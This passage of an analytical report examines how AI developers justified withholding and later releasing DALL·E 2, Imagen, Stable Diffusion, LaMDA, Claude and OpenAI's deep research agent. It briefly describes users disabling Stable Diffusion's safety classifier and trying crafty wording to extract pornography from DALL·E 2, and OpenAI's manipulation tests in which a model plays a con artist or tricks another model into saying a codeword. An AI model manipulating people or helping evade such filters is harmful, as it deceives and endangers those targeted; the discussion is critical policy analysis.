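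The rules on faces changed more often. OpenAI asked its early users not to share photorealistic pictures that included faces. The company's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) presented this as a precaution while OpenAI worked on biases the model had inherited from its training data. A month later, The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces* (2022) gave a different reason, that OpenAI had feared fraud with fake images of celebrities and politicians. By then testers could share realistic faces again if the people did not exist, a change OpenAI credited to two new measures against misleading content.

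On 20 July OpenAI opened a paid beta, a test version for a wider public. It rejected both uploaded photographs with realistic faces and requests for the likeness of a public figure. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) says these rules were meant to "minimize the risk of DALL·E being misused to create deceptive content".

Bias and deception are different hazards and need different remedies. OpenAI's main remedy for bias was a technique that made the people in its images more diverse. It introduced this in July, about a month after it had allowed realistic faces again. Either bias had never been the main reason for restricting realistic faces, or OpenAI no longer considered it a reason to wait.

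### Google's reasons for withholding Imagen

Google announced Imagen on 23 May, according to 9to5Google (2022). *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022) gives several reasons for releasing neither the code nor a public demo. One is that people could use such models for "harassment and misinformation spread". Another is that the training data came partly from LAION-400M, a set of captioned pictures from the web in which an audit had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. Google's own small tests also suggested that Imagen favoured lighter skin and matched professions to Western gender stereotypes. Because of the audit, Saharia, Chan and colleagues judged Imagen "not suitable for public use at this time".

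Imagen was also worse at drawing people than at drawing other things. When raters chose the more photorealistic of two pictures, one real and one by Imagen, they picked Imagen's about 39% of the time. That rose to about 44% when pictures of people were excluded, where 50% would mean that raters could not tell the difference. This is an odd danger to list, because a model that draws people badly is less useful for faking them. It makes more sense as a worry about quality, fairness or Google's reputation.

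Google Research's website for Imagen said that Google would not release the model for public use "without further safeguards in place". This was close to a release condition, but the website did not name the safeguards or say how well they had to work, so almost any new safeguard could have satisfied it.

Google began offering Imagen to selected cloud customers in May 2023, and that August it added an invisible watermark to the images. The watermark can help people recognise fakes, which partly addresses the concern about misinformation. But the Imagen paper's argument for withholding the model was mostly about stereotypes and the contents of the training data, which a watermark does not change.

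### Stable Diffusion

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion on 22 August 2022. Willison (2022) wrote in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* that one crucial difference from DALL·E was that "they released the whole thing". Anyone with a powerful enough graphics card could run the model at home. It needed 6.9 gigabytes of the card's memory, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*. The licence made users responsible for using it legally and ethically. The release included a safety classifier to remove unwanted pictures, but Stability AI said users could readily adjust its settings.

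Stability AI first gave the weights to researchers, and somebody leaked them online a few days before the public release. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew say in *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat* that the classifier did not work very well and that users could switch it off. New tools also let people fine-tune the model on three to five pictures of a particular person.

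Casper and his co-authors hold OpenAI partly responsible. OpenAI guarded its own model carefully, but it showed that such a model was possible and described much of its method in a paper, which made copies easier to fund and build. In Bostrom's terms, OpenAI withheld the data but released the idea. In its own document on DALL·E 2's limitations, which Vox quotes, OpenAI warned that the demonstration "could motivate various actors to increase their investment in related technologies".

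Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* traces the model to earlier research by Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser on latent diffusion, a method that Google's Imagen paper had already used as a comparison in May, so "copycat" is too strong a word for the technique. DALL·E 2 probably made people more willing to fund a free equivalent, but one might have appeared before long even if OpenAI had published nothing.

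| Date in 2022 | Change |
|---|---|
| April | OpenAI gives about 400 people access to DALL·E 2 |
| 18 May | OpenAI starts admitting up to 1,000 people a week |
| 23 May | Google announces Imagen and withholds it |
| 21 June | OpenAI lets users share realistic faces of invented people |
| 20 July | OpenAI starts inviting 1 million people and selling credits |
| 22 August | Stability AI publishes Stable Diffusion's weights |
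| 19–20 September | OpenAI lets users upload and edit photographs of real faces |
| 28 September | OpenAI ends the waitlist |
| 3 November | OpenAI opens DALL·E to software developers through an API |

Announcements from the time give the dates above for the beta and the weekly admissions. They are better evidence than a summary OpenAI published in September, which gives earlier dates of June for the beta and April for the weekly admissions.

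### How much the safeguards had improved

OpenAI told users in September that it was allowing face editing again because it had improved its safety system. In the message, quoted in PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator DALL-E Now Allows Users to Edit Human Faces* (2022), the company said its filters were "more robust at rejecting attempts to generate sexual, political, and violent content" and described requests from users, including a reconstructive surgeon who had been showing patients their likely results. About a week later, OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) gave much the same reason for opening the service to everyone: "Learning from real-world use has allowed us to improve our safety systems".

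Neither announcement gave a figure for the improvement. The numbers that OpenAI had published earlier in the year mostly measure something else.

The best-known figures come from May 2022, when early users had created over 3 million images with DALL·E 2. OpenAI's systems had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those flagged as violations. The Decoder calculated that this meant about 450 violations in 3 million images, but that assumes users downloaded or shared every image they made, so 450 is an upper limit on the confirmed cases. A low flag rate can also mean that a detector misses many violations. OpenAI had also selected these users because it trusted them, so they are a poor sample of the people likely to cause trouble.

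OpenAI reported that after it applied a new technique to reduce bias, users were 12 times more likely to say that DALL·E 2's images included people of diverse backgrounds. This large effect is unrelated to whether someone can use the system to fake a photograph of a person they know.

OpenAI published more detail about its work on the training data. Before training DALL·E 2, it removed violent and sexual images, about 5% of the dataset. This is a stronger barrier than filtering requests, because a model trained on few explicit pictures is bad at producing them. OpenAI found that the filters also cut the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14% and "man" by only 6%, so it gave some of the remaining images extra weight to compensate. These measures may explain why DALL·E 2 was fairly safe, but because they were all in place by April, they can't explain why OpenAI judged face editing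 unsafe in July and safe in September.

No figure is available for how often the new system stopped people from uploading a photograph of someone else and misusing it. OpenAI's policy required the consent of the person pictured, but software cannot tell from a photograph whether that person has agreed, and PetaPixel noted that it was unclear how OpenAI would enforce the rule.

Some outside evidence favours OpenAI. Casper and his co-authors, who were not sympathetic to the company, wrote after OpenAI removed the waitlist that its measures seemed to have been very successful. They had read posts by people who tried to get pornography out of DALL·E 2 with crafty wording, failed, and often got banned, and they knew of no clear case in which anyone had succeeded. These anecdotes suggest that the safeguards were good, but do not show that they had improved since the spring.

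### How much the free rival mattered

Stable Diffusion's release in August plausibly explains the September changes. OpenAI restored face editing four weeks after the release and ended the waitlist the following week. People who wanted a good image generator no longer had to wait in OpenAI's queue, because they could use Stable Diffusion for free.

The earlier dates fit badly with the idea that Stable Diffusion prompted OpenAI to loosen its restrictions. OpenAI relaxed its rule on invented faces in June. On 20 July, a month before Stable Diffusion's release, it began inviting a million people. If OpenAI had kept to its limit of 1,000 people a week, it had admitted only about 9,000 from the waitlist by then, so this was by far the largest widening of access in relative terms.

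But OpenAI had felt competition before August. Miles Brundage, its head of policy research, told Vox in the spring that some colleagues were excited to get DALL·E 2 out "because they were seeing that others were catching up". A free generator called DALL-E Mini, which had no connection with OpenAI, was already popular. The dates suggest that Stable Diffusion was not the sole cause of the loosening, but a more general fear of losing a lead could still explain it.

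OpenAI could also have argued honestly that Stable Diffusion had lowered DALL·E 2's marginal risk. Someone who wanted to make a fake nude could do so privately with Stable Diffusion, for free, and had little reason to use a service that kept records and banned offenders. Stable Diffusion was also more open than DALL·E 2, so OpenAI would not have been citing a competitor's restricted product to justify releasing something riskier. OpenAI didn't make this argument in September, perhaps because it did not want to defend itself by pointing to pornography made with a competitor's model, or perhaps because the comparison played no part in its decision.

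OpenAI kept its bans on sexual, violent and political pictures. If it had simply been matching its rival, it would have dropped them, since Stable Diffusion's users could make all of these. Keeping the bans is consistent with a sincere worry about harm, but also with wanting respectable customers, and PetaPixel described OpenAI as the more brand-friendly choice.

OpenAI also had a practical reason for the waitlist. Michigan Public (2022) reported that company officials worried the servers would crash if too many people used DALL·E 2 at once. A shortage of computing power would explain why OpenAI let people in gradually and later stopped limiting their number. It would not explain the rules on faces, because editing a face takes no more computing power than editing anything else.

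OpenAI would probably have ended the waitlist that autumn even without Stable Diffusion. Its decision to allow face editing seems more likely to have been a response, since it was still rejecting face uploads in July and there is little published evidence that its safeguards had improved. Outsiders would need that summer's test results, or a schedule showing whether OpenAI had planned the change before Stable Diffusion's release on 22 August, to settle the question, and OpenAI has published neither.

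Google, by contrast, waited almost nine months after Stable Diffusion's release before offering Imagen even to selected cloud customers. This is only modest evidence of its sincerity, because Google had no image business losing sales and had more to fear from an embarrassing picture than a start-up did.

### Public figures in 2025

OpenAI kept its block on public figures longer, until March 2025, when it built a new image generator into GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. In its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), OpenAI said it would no longer try to block every image of an adult public figure, and that public figures could opt out. It explained that the old approach had prevented useful work in education, history, satire and political speech. It continued to block photorealistic images of underage public figures, along with erotic and other prohibited content.

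OpenAI had decided that a blanket ban on fake pictures of politicians blocked too much legitimate speech and that narrower rules could catch most of the abuse. It did not claim that the pictures had become harmless. That change of mind can be reasonable, but it differs from the explanation OpenAI gave in September 2022. A developer can give more weight to the benefits even if the hazard stays the same, so outsiders can't check such a reason the way they could check a claim about a better filter.

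The same document describes the new generator's "marginal risks," by which OpenAI meant the risks that the model's new abilities added to those of the company's earlier systems. This is narrower than a comparison with everything else people could already use.

For video, OpenAI returned to something like its old rule. When it launched the video generator Sora 2 in September 2025, it limited access to invited users and restricted uploads of images showing photorealistic people, according to OpenAI's system card, a published account of the model's risks and safeguards. This suggests that OpenAI still took the danger seriously when a new medium made it worse.

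### Whether the hazard faded

Sexual images of real people were the clearest harm, and they appeared almost at once. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI lets DALL-E users upload and edit people’s faces* (2022) reported that by 20 September 2022 people had used Stable Diffusion to make nude images of celebrities. That autumn, Reddit banned several forums devoted to AI-generated pornography for breaking its rules on non-consensual intimate media.

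The trade then grew. In 2025 Will Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute counted almost 35,000 downloadable variants of image models that people had adapted to depict particular individuals. Many were adaptations of Stable Diffusion. Users had downloaded the variants almost 15 million times since November 2022, and 96% of the variants depicted women. Some of the targets were celebrities, and others had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram. The download count doesn't measure the number of victims, and some people will have used these files for harmless pictures, but many of the listings indicated that the variants were meant for making intimate images.

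Image generators have kept getting more realistic. In April 2026 OpenAI wrote that the greater realism of ChatGPT Images 2.0 could, without safeguards, allow "more convincing deepfakes, including political, sexual, or otherwise sensitive imagery" of real people. It repeated the warning later that year for version 2.5. The hazard that OpenAI named in 2022 was real and has grown, although the best-documented harm came through models that others released.

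This is compatible with a low marginal risk for any one model. Suppose that people make 1,000 fake sexual images a month with older tools, and that a free generator raises the total to 10,000. A second generator, about as good, raises it only to 10,400, because most people who wanted such images already had the first. A third raises it to 10,500, so its developer can truthfully say that the release added just 100 images a month. Once all three are available, withdrawing any one would make little difference, since its users would move to the others, but withdrawing all three would prevent 9,500 images a month. Each developer's estimate of its own marginal risk may therefore be correct, even though the estimates together leave out most of the harm.

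A law can apply to all the developers at once. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes new European Union bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which apply from 2 December 2026. A company that broke such a ban could hardly defend itself by showing that a rival's model would have produced the same picture. The bans will be harder to enforce against people who downloaded a model years ago and run it at home.

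## LaMDA and Claude: chatbots held back until ChatGPT appeared

Google and Anthropic both had working chatbots before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and both launched them in March 2023. Google said it worried about what its chatbot might tell people. Anthropic feared that a powerful chatbot would set other companies racing to build bigger ones. ChatGPT's launch removed much of Anthropic's reason for waiting, because the race had started anyway, but it didn't make Google's chatbot more truthful or less toxic.

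### LaMDA before ChatGPT

Google announced LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications) on 18 May 2021 (The Next Web, 2021). Google had trained it on dialogue so that it could follow a conversation as it changed subject. In the announcement, *LaMDA*, Google conceded that language models often struggle to stick to facts. It also warned that they can absorb biases, mirror hateful speech and repeat misleading information, and that people can misuse even a model trained on carefully vetted text.

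Google said it would keep scrutinising LaMDA while working to put it into products, which 9to5Google listed as Assistant, Search and Workspace. It did not call LaMDA too dangerous to release or set a condition for releasing it. Its warnings were milder than OpenAI's about GPT-2, and closer to a list of known faults in something it meant to sell.

In May 2022, the month it also withheld Imagen, Google announced an improved LaMDA 2 and a limited trial called AI Test Kitchen. In *Understanding the world through language*, Google promised to open the trial to "small groups of people gradually". Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, explained the limits four years later on the podcast Cheeky Pint. At the time, Google did not yet have a complete version trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to give more of the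 kind they prefer. He said the version he saw inside the company was "a lot more toxic", and that Google could not possibly have released it.

At a company meeting in December 2022, after ChatGPT became a sensation, Google employees asked whether the company had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, the head of AI, answered that Google faced much more "reputational risk" from wrong information and was therefore moving "more conservatively than a small startup", according to CNBC. Entrepreneur reported that he also said Google wanted to put language models into real products, but "it's super important we get this right". *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly* (Curry, 2022) quotes James Manyika, another senior executive, who spoke that month of "an extraordinary range of risks and challenges".

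LaMDA's founding product manager, Gaurav Nemade, later gave a similar account in a podcast interview summarised in *Google: LLM Frontier Over AGI Dreams*. He said the main obstacle to release was the risk to Google's reputation. LaMDA's answers fell far below the standard Google expected of Search, and executives feared that some would be embarrassing or dangerous. They also doubted that people would want a chatbot that often made things up.

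Reputation and safety overlap, since bad medical advice from a chatbot can hurt the patient and then, if the story gets out, the company. But a mistake about astronomy can embarrass a search company without hurting anyone, and bad advice in a private conversation can do harm that never becomes public. A company guarding its reputation will work hardest on the mistakes that people notice. It also has less to fear once a rival has released a chatbot first, because the public has got used to chatbots making things up, even though the mistakes are no less harmful.

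Some later coverage made Google's restraint sound more principled than Pichai had. Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026) reported him as saying the company chose to delay because of safety concerns. In the interview, Pichai did mention toxicity, but he also mentioned Search's high bar for quality and said Google had been "figuring out how to get it out". He added that Google may have missed a signal OpenAI had, since OpenAI could see from programming tools how fast its models were improving. Pichai was recalling an episode for which he had been criticised, so the remarks from December 2022 are probably a better guide to what Google thought at the time.

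### Google's change of standard

By January 2023 Google's leaders were treating ChatGPT as a threat to the company's $149-billion-a-year search business. Pichai had called its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, into several meetings about Google's AI plans, according to ETCentric's *Google Taps Page and Brin to Take on ChatGPT for AI Search* (2023). The New York Times obtained a presentation that described how Google would release AI products faster. A process called the "Green Lane" would push the staff who checked products for fairness and ethics to approve them sooner, and product teams would find ways to do some reviews themselves. The company would also "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take.

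Sam Altman of OpenAI tweeted that "'recalibrate' means 'increase' obviously". He ran the competitor whose product had prompted the change, but his reading is hard to dispute. A company can speed up its reviews without making them laxer, by hiring more reviewers or cutting idle time between steps, but accepting more risk means loosening the standard for release.

Suppose a company will release a chatbot only if it gives at most 100 false or harmful answers to 10,000 test questions, and it gives 300. The company can improve the chatbot until it gives only 90, or leave it unchanged and lower the standard by allowing 400. Outsiders see a release either way, but the chatbot is safer for users only if the company improved it.

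Lowering a standard can be reasonable, as in OpenAI's 2025 decision to allow pictures of public figures. Google's executives had doubted that people would want an unreliable chatbot, but ChatGPT's popularity showed that millions did. A company that learns its product has greater benefits than it expected has some reason to tolerate more errors than before. It should then say that it has changed its mind about the trade-off, without suggesting that the errors have gone away.

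Google demonstrated its chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and launched it in March. Mollman (2023) described the demonstration as "demoralizing". In April Pichai told a television interviewer that "no one in the field has yet solved the hallucination problem", meaning that language models tend to state falsehoods as fact. Murray (2023), who quoted the exchange, noted that Google had added a button that let people check Bard's answers with an ordinary search.

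Google may also have reduced some of the risk. Pichai had complained that the 2022 version lacked training from human feedback, and several more months of that training could have made Bard less toxic. But Google published no before-and-after figures, so it is unclear how much of the decision came from a better chatbot and how much from a greater willingness to release a flawed one. Pichai's own words show that factual errors, which Google had named as a problem in 2021 and again in December 2022, were still a problem. The reported plan to accept more risk is therefore the best available explanation of the timing.

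### Anthropic and the fear of starting a race

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety*, published on 8 March 2023, explains why the company held back Claude. Anthropic had a first version in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of offering it to the public. By March 2023 the company had begun to deploy Claude because "the gap between it and the public state of the art is smaller". The explanation comes in a passage about research that makes AI systems more capable. Anthropic kept most of this research private because it did not want to speed up progress, and it tried to be careful about demonstrations for the same reason.

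Most hazard claims are about harm from people who use the model, but this one was about harm from other developers. If a company released an impressive chatbot and the public loved it, investors would see money to be made. Rivals would then rush out their own versions with less testing and start training larger models sooner than they had planned. Anthropic warned in the same essay that competitive races could lead companies or countries to deploy untrustworthy systems. It also said it did not think the systems then available posed "an imminent concern", so it was not claiming that Claude itself would do much damage.

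Filters and safety training do little to reduce the danger that releasing a chatbot will start a race among developers. If anything, a polite and reliable chatbot would attract more customers and make rivals hurry more. A developer can reduce the danger by keeping quiet or by making the product less impressive. Otherwise, it has to wait for others to start the race.

Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic* reported in 2024 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, held Claude back because he wanted to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. NDTV reported that Amodei said on a podcast in February 2026 that Anthropic had waited to release its model until "someone else did", then concluded that "the arms race has kicked off" and it could go ahead. He thought the world had probably gained "a few months".

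The length of the delay is uncertain. Perrigo reports that Anthropic finished Claude in the summer of 2022, about three months before ChatGPT, while Anthropic's essay dates the training to the spring. Both could be right if Anthropic kept refining the model after first training it. In that case, the delay gained the world between three and about eight months, provided that releasing Claude would have set off the same reaction as ChatGPT did.

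Google's response to ChatGPT suggests that an earlier launch of Claude might have had much the effect Anthropic feared. Within two months of ChatGPT's launch, Google was planning to speed up its safety reviews and accept more risk. An article on the website of the AI Now Institute, a policy-research organisation, said ChatGPT had probably pushed others to deploy their models, and quoted the institute's managing director, Sarah Myers West, calling it "a race to the bottom". A launch by Anthropic, then a little-known company of about 50 people, might have attracted less notice, but OpenAI had not expected ChatGPT to be a sensation either.

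But some developers were already in a hurry. Amodei said that a couple of other companies could see how powerful the models were becoming. One person familiar with ChatGPT's development recalled being told that "we got to ship this in two weeks", according to Inside Retail. Keeping Claude private could only delay when customers and investors found out about the technology, since rivals already had it, and OpenAI could end that delay at any time.

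### One launch, two hazards

Suppose the chance of a race in the coming year is 20% if nobody launches a chatbot and 80% after the first launch. A second launch might raise it only to 85%, because the race is probably already under way. The first launch adds 60 percentage points and the second only five. A developer that sincerely feared starting a race could therefore release its chatbot soon after a rival's without having changed its mind.

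This does not work for false answers. Suppose people ask Bard a million questions a day and it gets 3% of them, or 30,000, badly wrong. If 60% of the questions would otherwise have gone to an equally unreliable ChatGPT, people would have received 18,000 bad answers anyway, and Bard adds 12,000. ChatGPT's presence reduces the harm that Google's release adds, but Bard is still wrong 3% of the time. Google also had a reputation for accuracy and far more users than a start-up, so Bard was likely to attract people who had never used a chatbot and would believe its answers.

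The difference affects how much each release should change our belief in the company's sincerity. Suppose again that a company only pretending to be worried would follow a rival with probability 0.95. A company sincerely worried about starting a race might follow with probability 0.9, because its reason for waiting has mostly gone. One sincerely worried about false answers might follow with probability 0.3, because its reason largely remains. Someone who initially put the chance that the company was sincere at 50% would lower it to 49% in the race case and 24% in the false-answers case. These figures are invented. Google's executives also said openly that reputation was part of their reason for waiting, so it would be unfair to treat Google as if it had claimed to care only about safety.

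Anthropic's argument has a gap too. The company wrote that the distance between Claude and the best public systems was *smaller*, which implies that Claude was still ahead in some respects. Releasing it would then have moved the public frontier forward a little and given rivals something new to match. A company that always waits until its lead is small before releasing can race indefinitely, adding only a small step each time.

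### What the sceptics make of it

Sceptics argue that Google was comfortable keeping LaMDA in the laboratory because it earned its money from search advertising, and a chatbot that answers questions directly gives people less reason to click on links. They say its concerns about accuracy mattered less once a competitor threatened that income. Fortune (2023) agreed that Google should not rush a chatbot into Search for its own sake, but wanted Pichai to spell out a plan to show that the company's reluctance was not just due to cost or a lack of strategy.

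Google had listed LaMDA's faults 18 months before ChatGPT existed, so it did not invent them to excuse being late. The faults were also real, as Bard later showed. In 2021 and 2022, commercial caution and concern for users were both reasons to hold the chatbot back, and outsiders could not have told which one decided the matter. By early 2023, Google had a commercial reason to launch while concern for users was still a reason to wait, and it launched Bard. That suggests concern for users was never enough by itself to hold back a product, which is a less serious charge than inventing the concern.

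Anthropic is harder to judge, partly because it published its explanation only when it was already deploying Claude, so outsiders could not check a release condition in advance. A young company might also have had ordinary reasons for not launching, such as a shortage of computing power or an unfinished product. Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, complained that the essay did not discuss the incentives of the company's founders, funders or staff, all of which would push it to go faster. Anthropic needed money. Sam Bankman-Fried had invested $500 million in it through FTX, his cryptocurrency firm, and by September 2023 it had raised billions from Google, Salesforce and Amazon, as Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023) reported.

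The investment motive explains why Anthropic would want to launch Claude, but not why it waited. A start-up that needed capital would have done better to show its product in the summer of 2022, when the public had nothing like it. Amodei called the delay "very commercially expensive" and said Anthropic had probably lost the lead in consumer AI because of it. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* reported that the company took about three years to catch up with OpenAI. CSET counted the delay as a costly signal because it meant giving up a commercial advantage.

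How costly the signal was depends on what Anthropic expected to lose, and the fortune ChatGPT made for OpenAI surprised nearly everyone. Elad Gil, who interviewed Pichai alongside the podcast's host, remembered ChatGPT's debut as "a little bit of a buried launch". If Amodei had no idea that a chatbot would be so popular, he thought he was giving up much less than the billions people now mention. But then he would also have had little reason to fear a race, because an unpopular chatbot would not start one. So if his stated fear was real, most of the sacrifice was real too. A sceptic who doubts one has to doubt both, and suppose that Anthropic wasn't ready.

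Perrigo reported that waiting also gave Amodei more credibility with many people in AI safety, who saw the decision as putting safety ahead of money. That goodwill helps a company recruit and be heard by governments, and Anthropic's executives have kept telling the story. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has accused the company of using a "veneer of safety" in its marketing and argues that it has always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to everyday chatbot errors. Her second point applies here, since Anthropic's account of the delay concerned what other companies might build later and had little to do with what Claude might get wrong in 2023.

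Amodei has answered such doubts by pointing to Anthropic's record. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company's commitments had held up "pretty well", though that was before it dropped its promise to pause, in 2026. He has been more tentative about the Claude decision, telling Perrigo that he suspected it was right but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

Anthropic probably did fear a race, and its release of Claude is not evidence against that. But its policy of waiting for somebody else to go first was weak, because such a policy restrains only the company in front, and restrains nobody once a competitor launches. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, Anthropic was selling what was by some measures the most capable AI system available to the public. Critics told Perrigo that by building such models Anthropic was adding to the competitive pressure it had once tried to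 avoid.

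## Deep research: a persuasion risk that kept a model out of the API in 2025

On 2 February 2025 OpenAI launched deep research, an agent (an AI system that works through a task in many steps by itself) that searches the web for 5 to 30 minutes and then writes a report. ChatGPT subscribers got access first, and software developers could not use it through the API until June. Between the two releases, OpenAI said it was rethinking how it assessed the risk of AI persuasion, then removed persuasion from the risks its main safety policy covers.

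Fear of mass manipulation is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation for OpenAI's decision to keep deep research out of the API. These events suggest it, but OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), in its published form, does not give persuasion as a reason. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) suggests a more ordinary reason for limiting access, since it describes the agent as "very compute intensive". The change in policy is well documented, and it matters whatever caused the delay.

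### Why an API could make mass persuasion easier

The system card argued that deep research was a poor tool for propagandists. It wrote impressive arguments, but it was slow, used a lot of computing power and had "low rate limits", so each user could make only a few requests. Anyone running a mass campaign would probably prefer a cheaper, faster and less wordy model.

OpenAI set the rate limits in ChatGPT and could change them without altering the model. At launch, a subscriber to ChatGPT's Pro plan could make 100 requests a month. A campaigner who wanted a researched profile of each of 100,000 voters would have needed 1,000 such accounts for a month. With an API, a program can request each profile, pass it to a faster model that writes a message to that voter, and send the message under a false name. The voter need not use ChatGPT or know that an AI system is involved. OpenAI can still monitor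 its API customers and limit their use, but it has to spot the campaign among many legitimate automated jobs.

Cost would remain an obstacle. In June, OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens (word fragments) that the larger deep research model read and $40 per million that it wrote. One developer on OpenAI's forum reported using about a million of each per question, which comes to $50. If profiling a voter took a tenth as many tokens, it would cost $5 with the larger model or $1 with a smaller one released alongside it, before search fees. Profiling 100,000 voters would then cost $500,000 or $100,000. A government could afford that but an ordinary spammer could not, so the system card's argument about cost still partly holds when the model is available through an API.

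### What OpenAI tested in February

The system card reports three persuasion tests. One, ChangeMyView, is named after a Reddit forum where people explain an opinion and invite others to argue against it. OpenAI collected posts and human replies from the forum and had its models reply to the same posts. Human evaluators graded the replies from 1 to 5 for persuasiveness. Across 3,000 evaluations, deep research and the other models scored between the 80th and 90th percentiles, meaning that a random reply from one of these models had roughly an 80–90% chance of getting a higher grade than a random human reply. OpenAI had not seen any model do far better than people, which it defined as scoring above the 95th percentile.

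These evaluators were judging arguments addressed to somebody else, so the test measures how persuasive a reply looks rather than how many people it persuades. The models also scored about the same, so the test is poorly suited to deciding whether a new one is more dangerous.

In MakeMePay, the model under test plays a con artist and another model, GPT-4o, plays somebody who has just received $100. Deep research got a payment in 36% of 1,000 conversations. In MakeMeSay, the model tries to get GPT-4o to say a secret codeword without GPT-4o guessing it. Deep research won 24% of the time, less often than GPT-4o did in the same role, while OpenAI's o3-mini won 62%. By that measure, OpenAI already had models that were better at manipulation than deep research.

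Both games measure how well one program can trick another, which may have little to do with tricking people. OpenAI also switched off web browsing for them, because the conversations didn't require outside information. But finding information is deep research's purpose and what most distinguished it from a chatbot. A real con artist would use that ability to learn about the victim, as the AI system did in Heiding and colleagues' phishing study.

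An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, rated the persuasion risk Medium on a scale of Low, Medium, High and Critical. It gave the same rating for cyberattacks, weapons and the model's ability to act autonomously. OpenAI's rules at the time allowed the company to deploy any model if every rating was Medium or lower once safeguards were in place.

OpenAI admitted that its tests were inadequate. The influence operations it had caught often depended on repeated exposure or emotional reliance, which a test of a single exchange cannot capture. The company wrote that it was "actively working to reconsider our approach to persuasion".

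### Persuasion leaves the framework

Seven weeks later, on 15 April, OpenAI published a new version of the policy that contained this release condition. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out which dangers OpenAI tracks and what it must do about them before releasing a model. The new version kept biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement as tracked categories but dropped persuasion.

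OpenAI gave three reasons. It already banned the use of its products to manipulate political views, and it investigated misuse. It thought that many persuasion risks needed solutions from society as a whole, such as laws on labelling AI-generated content. It also said that persuasion did not meet the new framework's criteria. These require a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible to bring about with older tools) and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

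OpenAI pointed to the definition of severe harm but did not explain why persuasion doesn't meet it. Propaganda has helped to cause deaths on that scale, so the definition does not obviously exclude persuasion. It is harder to show that an AI system would add enough to older methods of propaganda to cause severe harm that those methods would not. A company that wants to reserve its strictest rules for the worst dangers could reasonably leave persuasion out for that reason.

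Leaving persuasion out of the framework's second list, the *Research Categories*, is harder to justify. OpenAI created this list for capabilities that might contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria, including some that need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously. It had described persuasion in much the same way in February. Yet OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the Research Categories and left persuasion off both lists. Unless OpenAI had concluded that AI persuasion could never contribute to severe harm, the Research Categories were the natural place for it.

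Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI would no longer assess models for persuasion risk before releasing them, and would instead rely on its terms of service and on monitoring after release. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who asked not to be named, told them this seemed reasonable, arguing that persuasion is difficult to evaluate before a model is in use and is a vaguer danger than help with a chemical weapon or a cyberattack. Persuasion also has good uses. Researchers at Cornell and MIT had found that conversations with a chatbot could make people question conspiracy theories.

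The weaknesses of OpenAI's tests support the researcher's argument about measurement. But a danger that is hard to measure can still be large, and monitoring detects manipulation only after somebody has attempted it. Oren Etzioni, who had been broadly sympathetic to OpenAI over GPT-2, called the change a mistake "given the increasing persuasive power of LLMs" (large language models) and wondered whether the company was just chasing revenue. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on AI ethics, said the decision ignored context, since persuasion may be especially dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian states. The first framework was concerned with catastrophes, though, so harm to particular groups may be an argument for a different policy rather than for this one.

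*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, objects more directly to the criteria. OpenAI's old Critical level for persuasion described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. People persuaded by such a model would not want to undo the damage, and might not believe there was any. The harm could therefore be impossible to remedy even if it built up slowly. Nobody has shown that a model can be that persuasive, but the harm from less extreme persuasion can also be hard to undo. If a covert campaign swings a national election, exposing it a year later will not usually reverse the result.

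Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about the precedent, telling Goldman and Kahn it would be troubling if companies gave risks lower priority "just as AI systems seem to be inching up" on them. Her point applies even if OpenAI was right about persuasion, because outsiders need some way to tell whether a company changed its criteria for good reasons or for convenience.

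### From the new rules to the API

In June, OpenAI began selling deep research through its API. OpenAI's *Deep research in the API, webhooks, and web search with o3* describes the models as "the same deep research models available in ChatGPT" and says developers can now start the agent from their own programs, but it doesn't mention persuasion.

OpenAI released two deep research models in the API. One was a version of o3, as the February model had been, but in the announcement OpenAI compared it with the June ChatGPT version, not the version it had tested in February. The other was a version of o4-mini, which OpenAI dates to 26 June in the API. OpenAI had added a lighter deep research based on o4-mini to ChatGPT in April, two months after publishing the system card, so the card's test results don't cover it. The API version of the o4-mini model cost a fifth as much as the o3 version. OpenAI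 was therefore selling a cheaper deep research by June, after reassuring readers in February that propagandists would want something cheaper and faster than deep research.

OpenAI published safety findings for other models in the meantime, such as those for GPT-4.5 mentioned in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). But a score for GPT-4.5 cannot show how persuasive deep research would be in an automated campaign, and OpenAI cited no new test of that when it dropped the category or opened the API. The main safeguards it had listed against political manipulation, including training models to refuse some political persuasion tasks and investigating influence operations, were already in place in February.

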